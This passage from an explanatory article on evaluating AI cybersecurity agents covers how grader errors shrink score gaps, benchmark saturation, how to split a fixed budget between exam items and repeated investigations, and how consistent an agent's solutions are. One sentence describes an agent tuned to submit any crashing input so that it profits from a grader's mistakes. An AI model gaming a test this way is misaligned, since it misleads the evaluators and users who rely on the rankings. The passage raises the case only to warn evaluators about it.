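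Wrong labels do less harm when they affect all models equally. If the grader reverses a random share e of its verdicts, a model with true accuracy p scores e + (1 − 2e)p, so every gap between models is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e is 10%, a 5-point gap becomes 4 points, and detecting it as reliably takes about 56% more questions. But if one developer has tuned its agent to submit any input that causes a crash, that agent gains more from the errors than its rivals do. Adding tasks from the same source would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

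Saturation has a similar effect. If 5% of tasks reject correct answers, a perfect model scores 95%, however many tasks there are. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company had concluded by late 2025 that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin has an interest in saying so, and the claim was too strong for CyberGym, where a score of 83.1% still shocked the industry in April 2026. It is now much closer to true for CyberGym's Level 1. Harder tasks and corrected labels would make the scores informative again.

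### Three designs for one budget

Suppose an evaluator has $100 to test each model, with exam items costing 10 cents per run and investigations costing $1. The evaluator can afford 1,000 exam items, 100 investigations run once each, or 20 investigations run five times each. The next table assumes scores near 50%, correct labels, and the same variances and correlation between models as in the earlier examples.

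| Design | Smallest gap detected, unpaired | Smallest gap detected, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exam items, all from different reports | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 exam items, 13 per report, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 | 9.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 investigations, one run each | 19.8 points | 14.3 points |
| 20 investigations, five runs each | 36.5 points | 19.8 points |

The paired figure for the clustered exam assumes that differences between the models' scores are as strongly correlated within a report as the scores themselves. If the differences are less correlated, the exam can detect smaller gaps. The figures for 20 investigations are slightly optimistic because the sample is small.

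The exam detects the smallest gaps between models, but the gaps on investigations may be larger, as in the Alias Robotics results, where models differed more on practical tests than on knowledge tests. If two models differ by 3 points on the exam and 20 on investigations, the 100 investigations are more likely to show which is better, and the result is closer to what a SOC wants to know.

For a fixed number of runs, 100 different investigations always rank models at least as well as 20 repeated ones, because repeats do nothing about luck between items. The calculation changes when the budget also has to cover building the investigations. Let b be the cost of building one and c the cost of running both models on it once. In a paired comparison, the most efficient number of runs is:

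K = √[(b / c) × (variance between runs / variance between items)]

With the example's paired variances of 0.20 and 0.06, the best number of runs per investigation is about two if building an investigation costs the same as running it once, and about six if building costs ten times as much. A realistic investigation can easily cost far more than ten times as much to build as to run, so a team with only 20 investigations may be right to run each one several times.

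Repeated runs also measure how consistently an agent solves the same task. The agent that averaged 34.4% in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. A SOC that plans to let an agent close alerts unsupervised should care more about the 15.5%.
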